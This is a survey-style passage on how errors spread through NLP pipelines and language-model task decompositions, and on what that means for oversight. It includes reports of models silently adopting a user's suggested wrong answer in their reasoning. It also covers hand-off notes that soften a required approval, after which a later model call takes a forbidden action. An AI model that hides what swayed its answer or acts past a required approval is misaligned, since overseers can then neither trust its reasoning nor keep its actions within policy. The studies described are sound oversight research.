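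A splitting rule can also work in one kind of text and fail in another. Elkholy, Elmadani and colleagues (2026), in *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions*, examined about 122,000 Arabic sentences. A full stop marked the end of a sentence 94% of the time in encyclopedia articles but only 16% in religious texts, partly because the collection counts verses as sentences. Across all genres, 39% of sentence boundaries had no punctuation. A program that splits at full stops will therefore make errors throughout a religious text.

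### Why a 95% accurate tagger barely helped

Part-of-speech tags had long helped parsers, but neural parsers gained little from them. *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers* (Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2020) found that a tagger had to be about 98% accurate before its tags helped, and even then they helped only one of the two parsers tested. Perfect tags, however, greatly improved parsing.

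In a follow-up, *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021) worked out why. They trained parsers for 11 languages with different sets of tags, some of them partly blank.

| Tags the parser received | Average parsing score |
|---|---|
| None | 77.5 |
| All the tagger's tags, right and wrong | 77.7 |
| The tagger's correct tags, with its errors left blank | 79.6 |
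| Correct tags only for the words the tagger got wrong | 80.0 |
| Correct tags for every word | 81.8 |

The tagger labeled about 95% of words correctly, but its tags gave the parser only about 5% of the benefit of perfect tags. Correct tags for the few words it missed, which tended to be unfamiliar or to appear in unusual constructions, helped the parser more than correct tags for all the others. The easy tags mostly duplicated what the parser had already learned. When Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez tested what the parser had learned about word types without any tags, it made 62% of the same errors as the tagger.

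Wrong tags were also much worse than missing ones. The tagger improved parsing by 0.2 points with its errors included and by 2.1 points with them left blank. The experimenters needed the correct tags to find the errors, and the blanks may have hinted at which words were unusual. In practice, a tagger would have to detect its own likely errors, which Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez suggest as a goal.

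Segmentation errors probably did so much more damage partly because a parser given the wrong word boundaries usually has no other version of the sentence to use. A parser given a wrong tag still has the word itself and can learn to give the tag less weight.

### Hard inputs are hard at every stage

The overlap between the tagger's errors and the parser's is not unusual. Rayner, Carter and colleagues, in *Estimating Performance of Pipelined Spoken Language Translation Systems*, tested an English-to-Swedish system on 1,001 spoken utterances about air travel from a 1993 evaluation. When one stage failed, they supplied the correct output where they could and restarted the system from there. The grammatical analyser failed on 11% of the utterances the speech recognizer had got right and 36% of those the recognizer had got wrong, even though the analyser had been given the correct words.

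Multiplying the success rates of the four stages gives a predicted failure rate of 53.5% of utterances, but the system failed on only 46.2% because different stages often failed on the same utterance. This shows the effect of correlated worker errors, described earlier, in a working system. Rayner and colleagues thought the most likely cause was that developers had built all the stages around similar, typical sentences. Utterance length did not explain the effect, which was at least as strong in short utterances.

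The overlap also makes it misleading to simply compare cases where an early stage succeeded with cases where it failed. For a recent pipeline that assesses AI reviewers of research papers, *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) reports later-stage error rates of 31% after clean early output and 47% after flawed output, but attributes some of the gap to harder papers. The gold-input design avoids this problem because both runs use the same inputs.

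### Tracing a cascade inside the parser

Errors can also spread within a single stage. A parser builds a tree of links between words, and one wrong link can rule out several correct ones. Ng and Curran (2015), in *Identifying Cascading Errors using Constraints in Dependency Parsing*, measured this by forcing a parser to get one class of links right while it predicted the rest. Any improvement in the other links came indirectly from the correction.

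In one newspaper sentence, a parser got 9 of 17 links between words wrong, apparently because it made a small error inside a noun phrase and chose "expected" instead of "was" as the sentence's main word. Forcing the right main word reduced the errors to three, two of them new. Forcing the correct link for a subordinate clause instead left only the noun-phrase error. Someone looking at the finished tree would probably have blamed the main word and missed the better repair.

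The table gives results for one of the two parsers tested. That parser started with 91.3% of links correct, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Links forced to be correct | Errors corrected directly | Direct gain | Indirect gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noun phrases to the rest of the sentence | 312 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Prepositional phrases | 378 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Main word of the sentence | 77 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
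| Punctuation | 469 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

Errors with prepositional phrases were common but caused few others. Correcting punctuation, by contrast, repaired many other links, though the direct gain was small because the usual scoring ignores most punctuation. This parser did not allow links to cross, so a comma attached to a distant word could block the correct links in between. Errors in identifying the main word were rare but did a lot of damage for their number. As *Minor changes make a difference* (2021) points out, a single wrong link near the top can make the whole tree wrong for an application, so the percentage of correct links is an incomplete guide to a parser's usefulness.

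Ng and Curran corrected every error of a given class in a sentence at once, so they couldn't see how errors of the same class affected one another. Lê and Fokkens (2017), in *Tackling Error Propagation through Reinforcement Learning*, corrected individual decisions instead. Their parser worked through a sentence step by step and never went back. They fixed one wrong decision, parsed the sentence again, and repeated this until the tree was right. If a sentence had five wrong decisions but needed only three corrections, they counted the other two as consequences of earlier mistakes. By this count, only 27% of wrong decisions (1,399 of 5,177) resulted from earlier ones, even in a parser known for error propagation.

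A firm boundary can also stop errors from spreading. *Two-pass Discourse Segmentation with Pairing and Global Features* (2014) studied a system that splits sentences into smaller units and then works out how they relate across a text. The system finished analyzing each sentence before joining the sentences together, and errors in the small units had little effect beyond their own sentence. This works only if the sentence boundaries are right.

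### Remedies

One remedy was to pass on several possible outputs instead of only the best. Rayner and colleagues' speech recognizer sent 5 to 10 versions of each utterance to the grammatical analyser, and a later module chose the most plausible analysis. In 2006, Finkel, Manning and Ng proposed a more general method, in which each stage randomly samples one of its possible outputs according to their probabilities and passes it on. After many runs, the system takes the most common final answer. Suppose a segmenter gives one reading a probability of 40% and two others 30% each, and the two less likely readings lead to the same final answer while the first leads to a different one. Sampling would produce the shared answer about 60% of the time and so select it, whereas an ordinary pipeline would keep only the most likely reading and give the other answer. But if the segmenter gives the correct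 reading zero probability, the samples will never include it.

Another remedy was to train later stages on flawed input. Li and colleagues joined neighbouring sentences and cut them at unnatural places, then added the results to the translator's training data. This raised its score on fully automatic transcripts from 25.8 to 27.0 on one test set and from 21.3 to 22.0 on another. The translator improved about as much on perfect transcripts, so the gap in scores between the two kinds of transcript hardly narrowed.

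Training a parser on its own mistakes had a clearer effect on propagation. When Lê and Fokkens let their parser try different sequences of decisions and rewarded it for accurate trees, the share of knock-on errors fell from 27% to about 23%, and the total number of wrong decisions fell by 16%. *Dynamic Oracles for Top-Down and In-Order Shift-Reduce Constituent Parsing* (2018) found that a related method helped most with structures that took many steps to build, where an early mistake has more chances to spread. Like DAgger, both methods train the parser on situations that its own errors create.

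Joint models go further and choose the segmentation and the tags together, so that likely tags can influence where words are cut. Several studies from before neural networks found that this worked better than a pipeline. Brusilovsky and Tsarfaty found no advantage with a neural model. Their joint version scored 91.5 on Hebrew tagging, against 92.7 for segmenting first, and did much worse at finding names. They tried only a simple joint design, so other joint designs may do better.

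### Why end-to-end models won, and why oversight can't simply follow

An end-to-end model learns directly from examples of inputs and the desired final outputs, so nobody has to label the intermediate stages by hand. It has no interface at which an early guess becomes final, and it is trained to produce those outputs rather than accurate intermediate tags. The tagging experiments suggest another reason for the change, since the parsers had already learned from the words much of the information the tagger could provide.

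Elkholy and colleagues note that language-model systems still use sentence boundaries to divide text into chunks, and that large models are not always the best at finding them. A parser adapted to the task averaged 81.6 across four versions of their Arabic test, with and without punctuation and paragraph breaks, while the best of seven general language models averaged 75.1.

End-to-end training suits translation because people can supply many good translations. Scalable oversight lacks such examples, and training end to end would also leave the overseer without smaller steps to inspect. For example, someone who cannot judge a plan for a city's transit system gains little from a model that only approves it.

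The lack of correct answers also limits how far researchers can apply the gold-input design to oversight. Linguists can mark the right word boundaries in a Hebrew sentence, but when no person can judge a task as a whole, there may be no human-verified split to use as gold input. Researchers would have to measure the harm from bad splits on easier tasks, and it is uncertain how well the results would carry over to harder ones.

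## Experiments on what language-model pipelines lose between stages

A pipeline of language models can lose accuracy even when no stage makes a mistake, because a stage may pass on a correct but incomplete account of the task. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu and colleagues measured this loss without gold input by running the same pipeline twice and changing only whether the later stages could also see the original problem.

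Their main pipeline solves a mathematics problem in four model calls. The first lists the numerical quantities and the question, the second writes the expressions to compute, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format. In the strict version, each later stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version, every stage keeps the same prompt but also gets the original problem, which Bu and colleagues call re-grounding. The decomposition tax is the difference:

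tax = accuracy(full) − accuracy(strict)

The experiment covered 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Each model attempted 200 problems from GSM-Hard (school word problems with awkward numbers) and 200 from MATH-500 (competition problems). The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems each model solved, for the model with the largest tax and the three newest models.

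| Model | Single call | Four stages, full | Four stages, strict | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5 | 55.5 | 15.0 | 40.5 |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5 | 82.0 | 45.0 | 37.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 81.5 | 78.0 | 55.5 | 22.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 71.0 | 65.5 | 55.5 | 10.0 |

Most of the other models lost accuracy too. Of 20 models, 17 had a tax clearly above zero on MATH-500, and 16 did on GSM-Hard. (The remaining model couldn't run with the same output limit.)

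The full version also gives each stage more text to read, which might help by itself. To test this, Bu and colleagues gave three models a placebo on GSM-Hard, a copy of the problem with at most one word left visible. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1 point. A word problem with gaps in it seems to help almost as little as no problem at all. Showing half of the problem recovered almost none of the lost accuracy, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. Bu and colleagues had predicted that half the problem would recover at least 30%, but it did not for any of the three models.

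### What a list of quantities leaves out

An invented word problem reads, "Ana has 12 apples, three times as many as Ben. How many do they have together?" A stage told to list the quantities and the question might write "12 apples; three times; total number of apples". Every item is correct, but the next stage can't tell whether Ben has 4 apples or 36. The listing stage followed its instruction, so this is a decomposition error. As in the drug example, the relation between the items is lost.

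Bu and colleagues tested this in a three-stage pipeline by rewriting one stage's instruction and changing nothing else. These are the taxes for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points.

| What the stage has to pass on | As prose | As a list |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities, question and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities and question | 11.5 | 36.5 |

For gemma-3-12B, an extreme case, asking for the relationships as well cut the tax on the list from 36.5 points to 7.0. It also lowered the tax for all nine models tested on MATH-500 and for three of the four tested on GSM-Hard. On average across the nine models and both formats, keeping the relationships gained 6.3 points, and writing prose instead of a list gained 5.2.

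Part of the effect also came from the prompt's wording. When Bu and colleagues reworded the three-stage pipeline without mathematical vocabulary such as "numerical quantities", the tax on the shorter list fell by 11.5 to 35 points for each of the seven models that had one. Many competition problems depend on something other than numbers, so asking for the numbers may have been the wrong request. The same rewording did not help in a four-stage pipeline, where gemma-3-12B's tax rose from 35.5 points to 45. It is therefore hard to predict from the wording of a prompt how much an interface will lose.

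### Where to show the problem again

Bu and colleagues tested whether an early stage is the best choice when only one stage can see the original problem again. It is the obvious choice because everything later depends on it. In their pipeline, the first interface passes on a full restatement, and the second passes on only a condensed list.

Re-grounding the stage after the condensed list worked better than re-grounding the stage that wrote it, for all seven models on both benchmarks. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding every stage gained 25 points, re-grounding only the stage after the list gained 23.5, and re-grounding only the stage that wrote the list lost 2.5. All seven models did slightly worse on MATH-500 with only the list-writing stage re-grounded than with no re-grounding. Re-grounding that stage didn't help because it already had a full restatement, and its instruction still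 made it discard most of it.

Bu and colleagues also tested a more ambitious rule, which failed. They expected a condensed input to hurt a stage's performance only if the stage had to output an expression immediately, not if it could reason through the problem first. They recorded predictions from this rule before running two new pipelines. In one of them, a stage of each kind received an equally condensed list. The table shows how many points each stage gained from re-grounding on GSM-Hard.

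| Model | Must answer immediately | May reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 27.0 |
| gemma-3-12B | 9.0 | 46.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 24.5 |
| phi-4 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

The result was the opposite of the prediction on every model. The stage that could reason before answering was also the one that solved the problem, so either feature might explain why it depended most on the original. For now, the only reliable way to find which stage depends on it most is to give each stage the original in turn and measure the result.

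The study originally aimed to build a program that would read a pipeline's prompts and choose which stages to re-ground. Bu and colleagues never scored that program's seven main predictions and later withdrew them, and their data contradict five. The 40-point loss is far too large to be due to chance, but the detailed claims about its causes deserve more caution.

### How far the result extends

The strict version withholds both the original problem and the outputs of earlier stages, which is more than many pipelines in use withhold. Least-to-most prompting, a well-known method, carries every earlier answer forward. Bu and colleagues wrote their main pipelines by hand, and both main benchmarks are mathematical. They could make a clean comparison on only one other task, a letter puzzle called LastLetter. In four comparisons on two models, the tax averaged 2.6 points on LastLetter and 19.5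 on MATH-500. They also never let the strict version use the full version's extra tokens in some other way, such as for a second attempt.

Re-grounding didn't make splitting problems of this size worthwhile for accuracy either. Across all 444 comparisons, the full pipeline was on average 7 points less accurate than a single call to the same model. Where the strict pipeline was well behind a single call, re-grounding typically closed 63% of the gap. An overseer has another reason to split problems, which is to get parts that can be checked.

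### Isolation makes the parts easier to check

A model's step-by-step explanation may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the reasoning that produced the answer. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether splitting a question into parts makes explanations more faithful. They used a model from the Claude 1.3 generation and 1,200 multiple-choice questions from four datasets.

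One experiment compared three ways for a model to answer a question. In ordinary chain of thought, the model reasons freely and then answers. In the second method, it writes subquestions and answers them in one continuous text. In the third, factored decomposition, it answers each subquestion in a separate context that doesn't contain the original question. A final call to the model then receives the original question and all the subanswers.

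| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Final answer changes after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The second row comes from inserting an error into the written reasoning and letting the model continue. With chain of thought, the model gave the same answer nine times out of ten, so an overseer who checked that reasoning would have learned little about where the answer came from. In the third row, the user's message included a wrong answer the user claimed to believe. The model often adopted this suggestion without mentioning it in its reasoning. Separate contexts reduced this effect because a worker that never sees the suggestion can't be swayed by it. The calls that split the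 question and gave the final answer could still see the suggestion, which may explain the remaining 9.2 points.

In experiments by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, having a model answer subquestions separately lowered accuracy by 4.2 points compared with chain of thought. The model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. When a subquestion went unanswered, the model might repeat it instead of fixing it. The researchers didn't know whether training would eliminate the loss of accuracy.

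Isolation keeps misleading material away from the workers and lets a person check each answer separately, but it also withholds the relationships that Bu and colleagues had to put back. Their repair, showing every stage the original problem, would also bring back the user's wrong suggestion. The two studies leave open how much faithfulness survives this re-grounding. Bu and colleagues point out that the 2023 study had no version with separate calls that all saw the question, and their own study measured only accuracy. One could try to pass on the relationships without the suggestion, but the decomposer would have to distinguish the two.

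### Summaries of summaries

Many systems now pass work along in short notes, either between agents or when one agent fills its context window. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure what such notes lose. The weakest model tested won 0.6% of rounds with no help and 95.8% with a 300-character statement of the rules, so the rules fit in a short note.

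In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds of a game and kept its whole history. In the other, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each agent left its successor a note of at most 300 characters. All six models learned less in the chain. After eight rounds, the chain had learned about as much as the single agent had after four.

Liu then changed one thing at a time. When each new agent received the complete record of earlier rounds, the loss disappeared, so replacing the agent did not cause it. In another version, the next agent still got only a 300-character note, but the note's writer could consult the complete record. This recovered between 70% and 82% of the loss in the games where it was largest. GPT-6.1 Sol's notes contained 47% of a game's rules when the record was available and 24% when it was not. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous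 one. Telling the writer to record evidence, or to list what was confirmed and what was still open, changed little.

Giving a stage the original material seems to help when the stage lacks that material and doesn't then have to discard it. The writers in Liu's chain lacked the evidence and weren't told to discard most of it. In the mathematics experiments, the original didn't help the stage that wrote the list, which already had a full restatement and an instruction to discard most of it.

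A hand-off note can also include the right fact without conveying its consequence. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated office tasks in which one model call, acting as a reviewer, correctly finds that an action has to wait, for example because nobody has approved sending a document. A second call writes a hand-off note, and a third acts on the note without seeing the policy. In one case, the note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the third call issues a request to send the document.

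The experimenters steered the hand-offs towards particular kinds of distortion, so their figures don't show how often distortion occurs without steering. When the hand-off left the problem for someone else, the requirement lost its force in 76.7% of cases, and 60.8% ended in a forbidden action. The last model call was also instructed to treat mere caveats as no obstacle, which probably made forbidden actions more common.

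Sun and colleagues then tried two repairs on a set of damaged hand-offs. Restoring the full description of the obstacle cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Instructing the last call to check for authorization cut them to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the hand-offs were still defective. An overseer who looked only at the final actions would have judged the repairs almost equally good. The difference would matter if another worker used the same hand-offs without that instruction.

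### When splitting pays for itself

There is a general argument that passing messages can only lose information. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything a single model can see, and *M* a message written from *C*. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) applies a standard theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

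Here I(Y; M) is the amount by which knowing the message reduces uncertainty about the answer. An ideal reader of the message cannot do better than an ideal reader of the full context. But actual models often make more mistakes as their context grows, so a short, incomplete message may be more useful to them than a long, complete record.

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, turn this into a calculation. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger, one transaction per step. They measure risk as −log(probability of success), so that the risks of successive steps add up. With the plausible numbers they chose, each earlier transaction in the agent's context adds 0.002 to the risk of a step. Over *L* steps a single agent accumulates an extra risk of

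0.002 × L(L − 1)/2

If a fresh agent takes over at every step, this burden disappears, but each hand-off adds 0.02 for lost information and 0.0015 for reading the summary. The total is 0.0215 × (*L* − 1). The two burdens are equal at 21.5 steps, so splitting is better from 22 steps onwards. If longer contexts did no harm, splitting would never be better.

In a test with the model gpt-oss-20B, Anchan and Sen measured the two losses separately and predicted that agents taking five steps each would start to win on ledgers of 10 steps. They did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. The experiment included no ledgers shorter than 20 steps, so it confirmed which system wins on long tasks but didn't test where the advantage begins. A ledger also divides naturally into transactions, so nobody had to find a good split.

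On other tasks, performance depends mostly on finding a good split. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to follow investors' transactions through long price tables. A split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5, while automated frameworks gained at most 6.6 points. The expert's split barely helped the weaker GPT-4o, whose score rose from 22.1 to 22.6, presumably because it couldn't do the individual parts reliably either.

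Searching for a good split can also work. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that breaks written policies into simple conditions and looks for a set that the small model GPT-5.4 nano can apply accurately. With the resulting splits, two cheaper open models were about as accurate as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro working on the undivided tasks. Such a search needs a way to tell which splits give correct results, and an overseer doesn't have one on tasks that nobody can grade.

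### Errors that move instead of disappearing

A better way of splitting a task may remove one kind of error and leave another. Iyer, Khetharpal and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs*, studied a system that turns plain-language rules for a call centre into workflow graphs. For example, a rule might raise a waiting customer's priority every ten seconds and end the conversation after three minutes. The graph has to contain the right actions, the conditions for each, and their order.

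The original system had a model write the whole graph at once. In the new one, a first call selects the building blocks the rule needs, a second writes a compact description, and an ordinary program expands this into the finished graph. In tests on 635 artificial rules with four models, the split versions cut omissions from 12.6 to 5.7 per 100 rules. Ordering errors, which made up almost half of all failures, fell less consistently. They rose from 12.5 per 100 rules to 13.7 in one split version but fell to 9.1 in the full system. Confusions between "and" and "or" hardly changed. These counts are approximate because they come from automatically sorting an AI judge's explanations.

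The program could take over the repetitive expansion, but the model still had to work out which actions depended on which. Iyer and colleagues had also tried having the model write a plan first and fill in the details later, but the omissions then appeared in the second step. They concluded that decomposition moves the bottleneck without removing it.

Errors also moved in Santos's tax-law experiment, where 39 of the 46 wrong results from the five-worker arrangement first went wrong at the final decision. Two workers got 83% of cases right, compared with 76.5% for a single agent with a similar token budget. None of the four main comparisons, including this one, was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

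Santos also made a decomposition error while building the experiment. The worker that made the final decision had to calculate the tax, but the specification left the invoice amounts out of that worker's input, so it saw them only if an earlier worker happened to repeat them. In the two-worker arrangement, cases that needed an amount failed every time. Santos found the fault, added the missing input and reran the whole main experiment. This happened in a small task that one person had designed in detail, with known correct answers for every step. Without those answers, the failures might have looked like poor work by the last worker.

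### Do stronger models lose less?

The three newest models that Bu and colleagues tested had an average tax of 23.2 points on MATH-500, compared with 33.8 for three older ones. The improvement was uneven, as gemma-4-12B, the best of the new models at solving problems in a single call, had the largest tax of the three. All of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones.

In the call-centre study, which included larger models, the benefit of a good split depended on how much room for improvement the model had. Switching to the full split system raised the share of valid graphs from 56.4% to 80.6% for GPT-5.3-chat but only from 84.1% to 88.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, although GPT-4.1, the weakest model, gained nothing.

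When a task is split well, the strength of the worker models may hardly matter. *Decompose, Don't Expand* (2026) compared nine models, from one with half a billion parameters to Claude Fable. Once a program had divided the task, all nine scored the same at choosing the right operation. The program relied on labels written by a human author, and writing those labels was the one job that could not be divided this way. A stronger model would therefore be most useful as the decomposer.

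Liu offers the most direct evidence on a recent leading model, since GPT-6.1 Sol was among the six tested. Models lost nothing in games they could work out within two rounds or couldn't learn at all. They lost the most in games between these extremes, and a stronger model only shifted the loss to harder games. This is discouraging for oversight, because people split tasks for checking when the tasks are near the limit of what they or their models can understand.

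## Claim splitters and grading rubrics used as checkers

Fact-checking is a good place to test whether splitting helps a checker, because people have already labelled many claims by hand. Researchers can give a system the same claims whole and in parts and compare its mistakes. Two early systems, FActScore and SAFE, set the pattern for later ones. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, divided model-written biographies into single facts and reported the share that the evidence supported. SAFE followed in 2024. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes it as dividing a long answer into single facts, searching Google for each and rating them one at a time.

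Scores for single facts show a reader where an answer goes wrong, but using them to judge the whole text has had mixed results. *MiniCheck* (2024) tested the rule that a claim is true only if all of its two to four facts are true. GPT-4's performance hardly changed, while smaller models built for fact-checking got better in some cases and worse in others. Since splitting also made checking two to four times as expensive, the paper advised against splitting until it clearly improved accuracy.

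Models seem to split sentences much as people do. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators divided 211 of 277 sentences into the same number of claims, using mostly the same words. ChatGPT made more claims for 48 of the rest and fewer for 18. But a split that looks natural to a person may still be wrong for the system that uses it.

### Strong checkers, weak checkers and long texts

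Hu and colleagues compared three splitting prompts with no splitting. The table shows balanced accuracy, which averages a system's accuracy on supported texts with its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50.

| Texts and checker | Whole | VeriScore split | WiCE split | FActScore split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
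| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the Wikipedia claims, AlignScore was barely better than guessing and gained two points from the FActScore split, which was the finest. MiniCheck was much better to begin with and lost nine points from the same split. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. They explain this as a trade-off, in which splitting pays if

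A(part) × (1 − E<sub>d</sub>) × (1 − E<sub>r</sub>) > A(whole) × (1 − e<sub>r</sub>)

Here A is the checker's accuracy on a text of a given difficulty, e<sub>r</sub> is the chance that one search returns misleading evidence, E<sub>r</sub> is the accumulated chance over all the searches that the parts need, and E<sub>d</sub> is the chance of a decomposition error. Suppose e<sub>r</sub> is 5%, E<sub>r</sub> is 10% and E<sub>d</sub> is 5%. If a weak checker judges 60% of whole claims and 75% of parts correctly, splitting raises its overall accuracy from 57% to 64%. If a strong checker judges 85% of whole claims and 90% of parts correctly, splitting lowers its overall accuracy from 81% to 77%, because its accuracy improves less on parts while splitting adds the same chances of error.

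Hu and colleagues did not measure the error terms separately, but one of their experiments suggests that bad splits can cause much of the drop in score from splitting. They had a model look for errors in each split and revise it. With GPT-4o-mini checking ChatGPT's answers, this raised the score for the FActScore split from 57.9 to 67.0, slightly above the score for whole answers. The revised splits may also have needed fewer searches, so the gain may not be due to better wording alone. On political claims, the same revision raised the score by only half a point.

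FActScore's prompt, which asks for the smallest possible facts, mostly erred by splitting claims too finely and repeating them, while VeriScore's prompt more often left out context.

Longer texts gained more from splitting. Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and told a model to split each text into a set number of subclaims. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of cases a system finds with the share of its findings that are correct. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 with no split to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 with no split to 0.73 with six subclaims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine.

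However, this test favoured splitting. The experimenters labelled a text unsupported if any of its sentences was false, so the label depended only on whether each sentence was true. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) reports a test on claims whose facts depend on each other. The claims come from HoVer, where a checker has to follow a chain of two, three or four linked facts. MiniCheck judged each claim both whole and split, with the right evidence supplied in both cases.

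| Linked facts in the claim | Whole | Split | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.2 |
| Three | 71.7 | 61.7 | 10.0 |
| Four | 67.0 | 53.1 | 13.9 |

Here the more complex claims lost more, and bad searches can't be the reason. Together, the two experiments suggest that how a text's parts are connected matters more than how much the text contains. Splitting seems to help a checker when the text makes many separate statements, and to hurt when it makes a few that depend on one another, as in the drug example.

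Zheng and Lee propose checking claims without splitting them into separate subclaims. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to go through a claim's key facts in one continuous piece of reasoning. It averaged 82.1 across six tests, compared with 77.0 for OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-preview. However, the small model had trained on 55,000 examples from the same collections as the tests, so the margin is weak evidence about the effect of splitting. A single piece of reasoning also gives an overseer no separate answers to check.

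### Matching evidence to each part

A worker who judges one subclaim needs evidence about that subclaim. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested how much this matters, using rumours that spread on Twitter during five breaking news events. A fixed FActScore-style split, reviewed by hand, gave 1,169 subclaims for 399 rumours. Annotators read news articles from within two days of each event, labelled every subclaim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences that settled it.

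Qwen3-14B then judged the rumours. It reached an F1 of 0.564 when given a whole rumour and its articles. The table gives its scores when it also received the subclaims, each followed by either the full set of articles or only the sentences the annotators had marked. The figures for model-generated labels come from a smaller test set and are only roughly comparable.

| Evidence after each subclaim | Labels from people | Labels from a model | No labels |
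|---|---|---|---|
| All the articles, repeated | 0.587 | 0.434 | 0.581 |
| Only the matching sentences | 0.627 | 0.596 | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting helps when each subclaim has its own matching evidence. This holds in the first column, but the labels used there are the correct answers to the subtasks, which a working checker would have to find itself. With matching sentences and no labels, the model did slightly worse than on whole rumours. The combination closest to a working system, with repeated articles and labels from a model, did worst. On two other collections, which had no matched evidence, giving the model unlabelled subclaims lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688 and from 0.737 to 0.725.

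The correct labels also helped surprisingly little. Even with a person's answer for every subclaim and the right sentences beside it, the model reached only 0.627. One reason may be that the annotators left about a third of the subclaims unverified, since two days of news coverage often didn't settle them. An overseer who knew all that could be known about the subclaims would still have had to judge the whole claim.

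The kind of mistake in the labels may also have mattered. A second labelling model had an F1 of 0.46 on the subclaims, well below Qwen's 0.57, but it answered "unverified" more than twice as often. With matching sentences, its labels led to almost the same final result, 0.584 against 0.596. Akhter and colleagues think that a worker that abstains does less damage than one that gives a wrong answer. The evidence for this is weak, because results with the second model varied widely between runs.

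Splitting has a better record as a way to search for evidence. In *QuanTemp*, the benchmark of numerical claims, the best splitter turned each claim into yes-or-no questions and searched for each one. This raised F1 (averaged over the true, false and conflicting classes) from 52.5 to 57.1. Comparisons, which splitters easily spoil, gained the most, rising from 40.7 to 53.6. They gained because the model that gave the verdict saw the original claim alongside the questions and evidence, so it could still read a relation that the questions had lost. Each claim had three evidence snippets with or without splitting, so the gain came from finding better ones.

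Even so, some splits went wrong. One claim was that American discretionary spending had risen by over 20% in two years excluding the stimulus and by over 80% including it. A second splitter, Program-FC, cut this into fragments that included "If you don't include, discretionary spending has increased", and the system called the claim true. With the better splitter's questions, the verdict was "conflicting". Program-FC left another claim, about a tax increase of $794 for families earning $86,000, unsplit, and the system missed that it was false. *QuanTemp* gives these as examples and does not report how often either fault occurred.

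### Joining many answers

The rule for combining verdicts on subclaims matters more as a splitter produces more of them. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FActScore prompt splits a Bing Chat answer into 73 subclaims on average. If a checker errs on 2% of subclaims and accepts an answer only when all 73 pass, it will reject 77% of error-free answers.

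For long answers, Magomere and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean with a threshold of 0.5, as Hu and colleagues do. This rule has the opposite weakness. Suppose, as in the drug example, that the checker gives one false subclaim 0.05 and all the others 0.95. The combined score is 0.5 with 20 subclaims and 0.76 with 73, so an answer with more than 20 subclaims would pass even though the checker was almost certain that one was false. The benchmark counts an answer as unsupported if any claim in it is false, so the rule contradicts the benchmark's definition. That may partly explain why none of the splitters that Magomere and colleagues tested reached a balanced accuracy above 57 on these answers.

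### Splitters that learn from the checker

If each checker works best with subclaims of a different size, one prompt can't suit them all. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* reports that Llama 3 8B, with retrieved evidence, was most confident about claims containing a single fact, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims containing four. The paper's method trains a small network to decide whether to split each subclaim again. The new subclaims have no true-or-false labels, so the network learns from the checker's confidence instead of its accuracy. Confidence is measured as the gap between the probabilities the checker gives to "true" and "false", and the network is rewarded for a split if the checker is more confident about the pieces than it was about the original.

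The checker did become more confident, but not always more accurate. For claims of four facts with retrieved evidence, replacing the FActScore prompt with the learned splitter changed the results as follows.

| Source of the claims | Confidence, prompt | Confidence, learned | Accuracy, prompt | Accuracy, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
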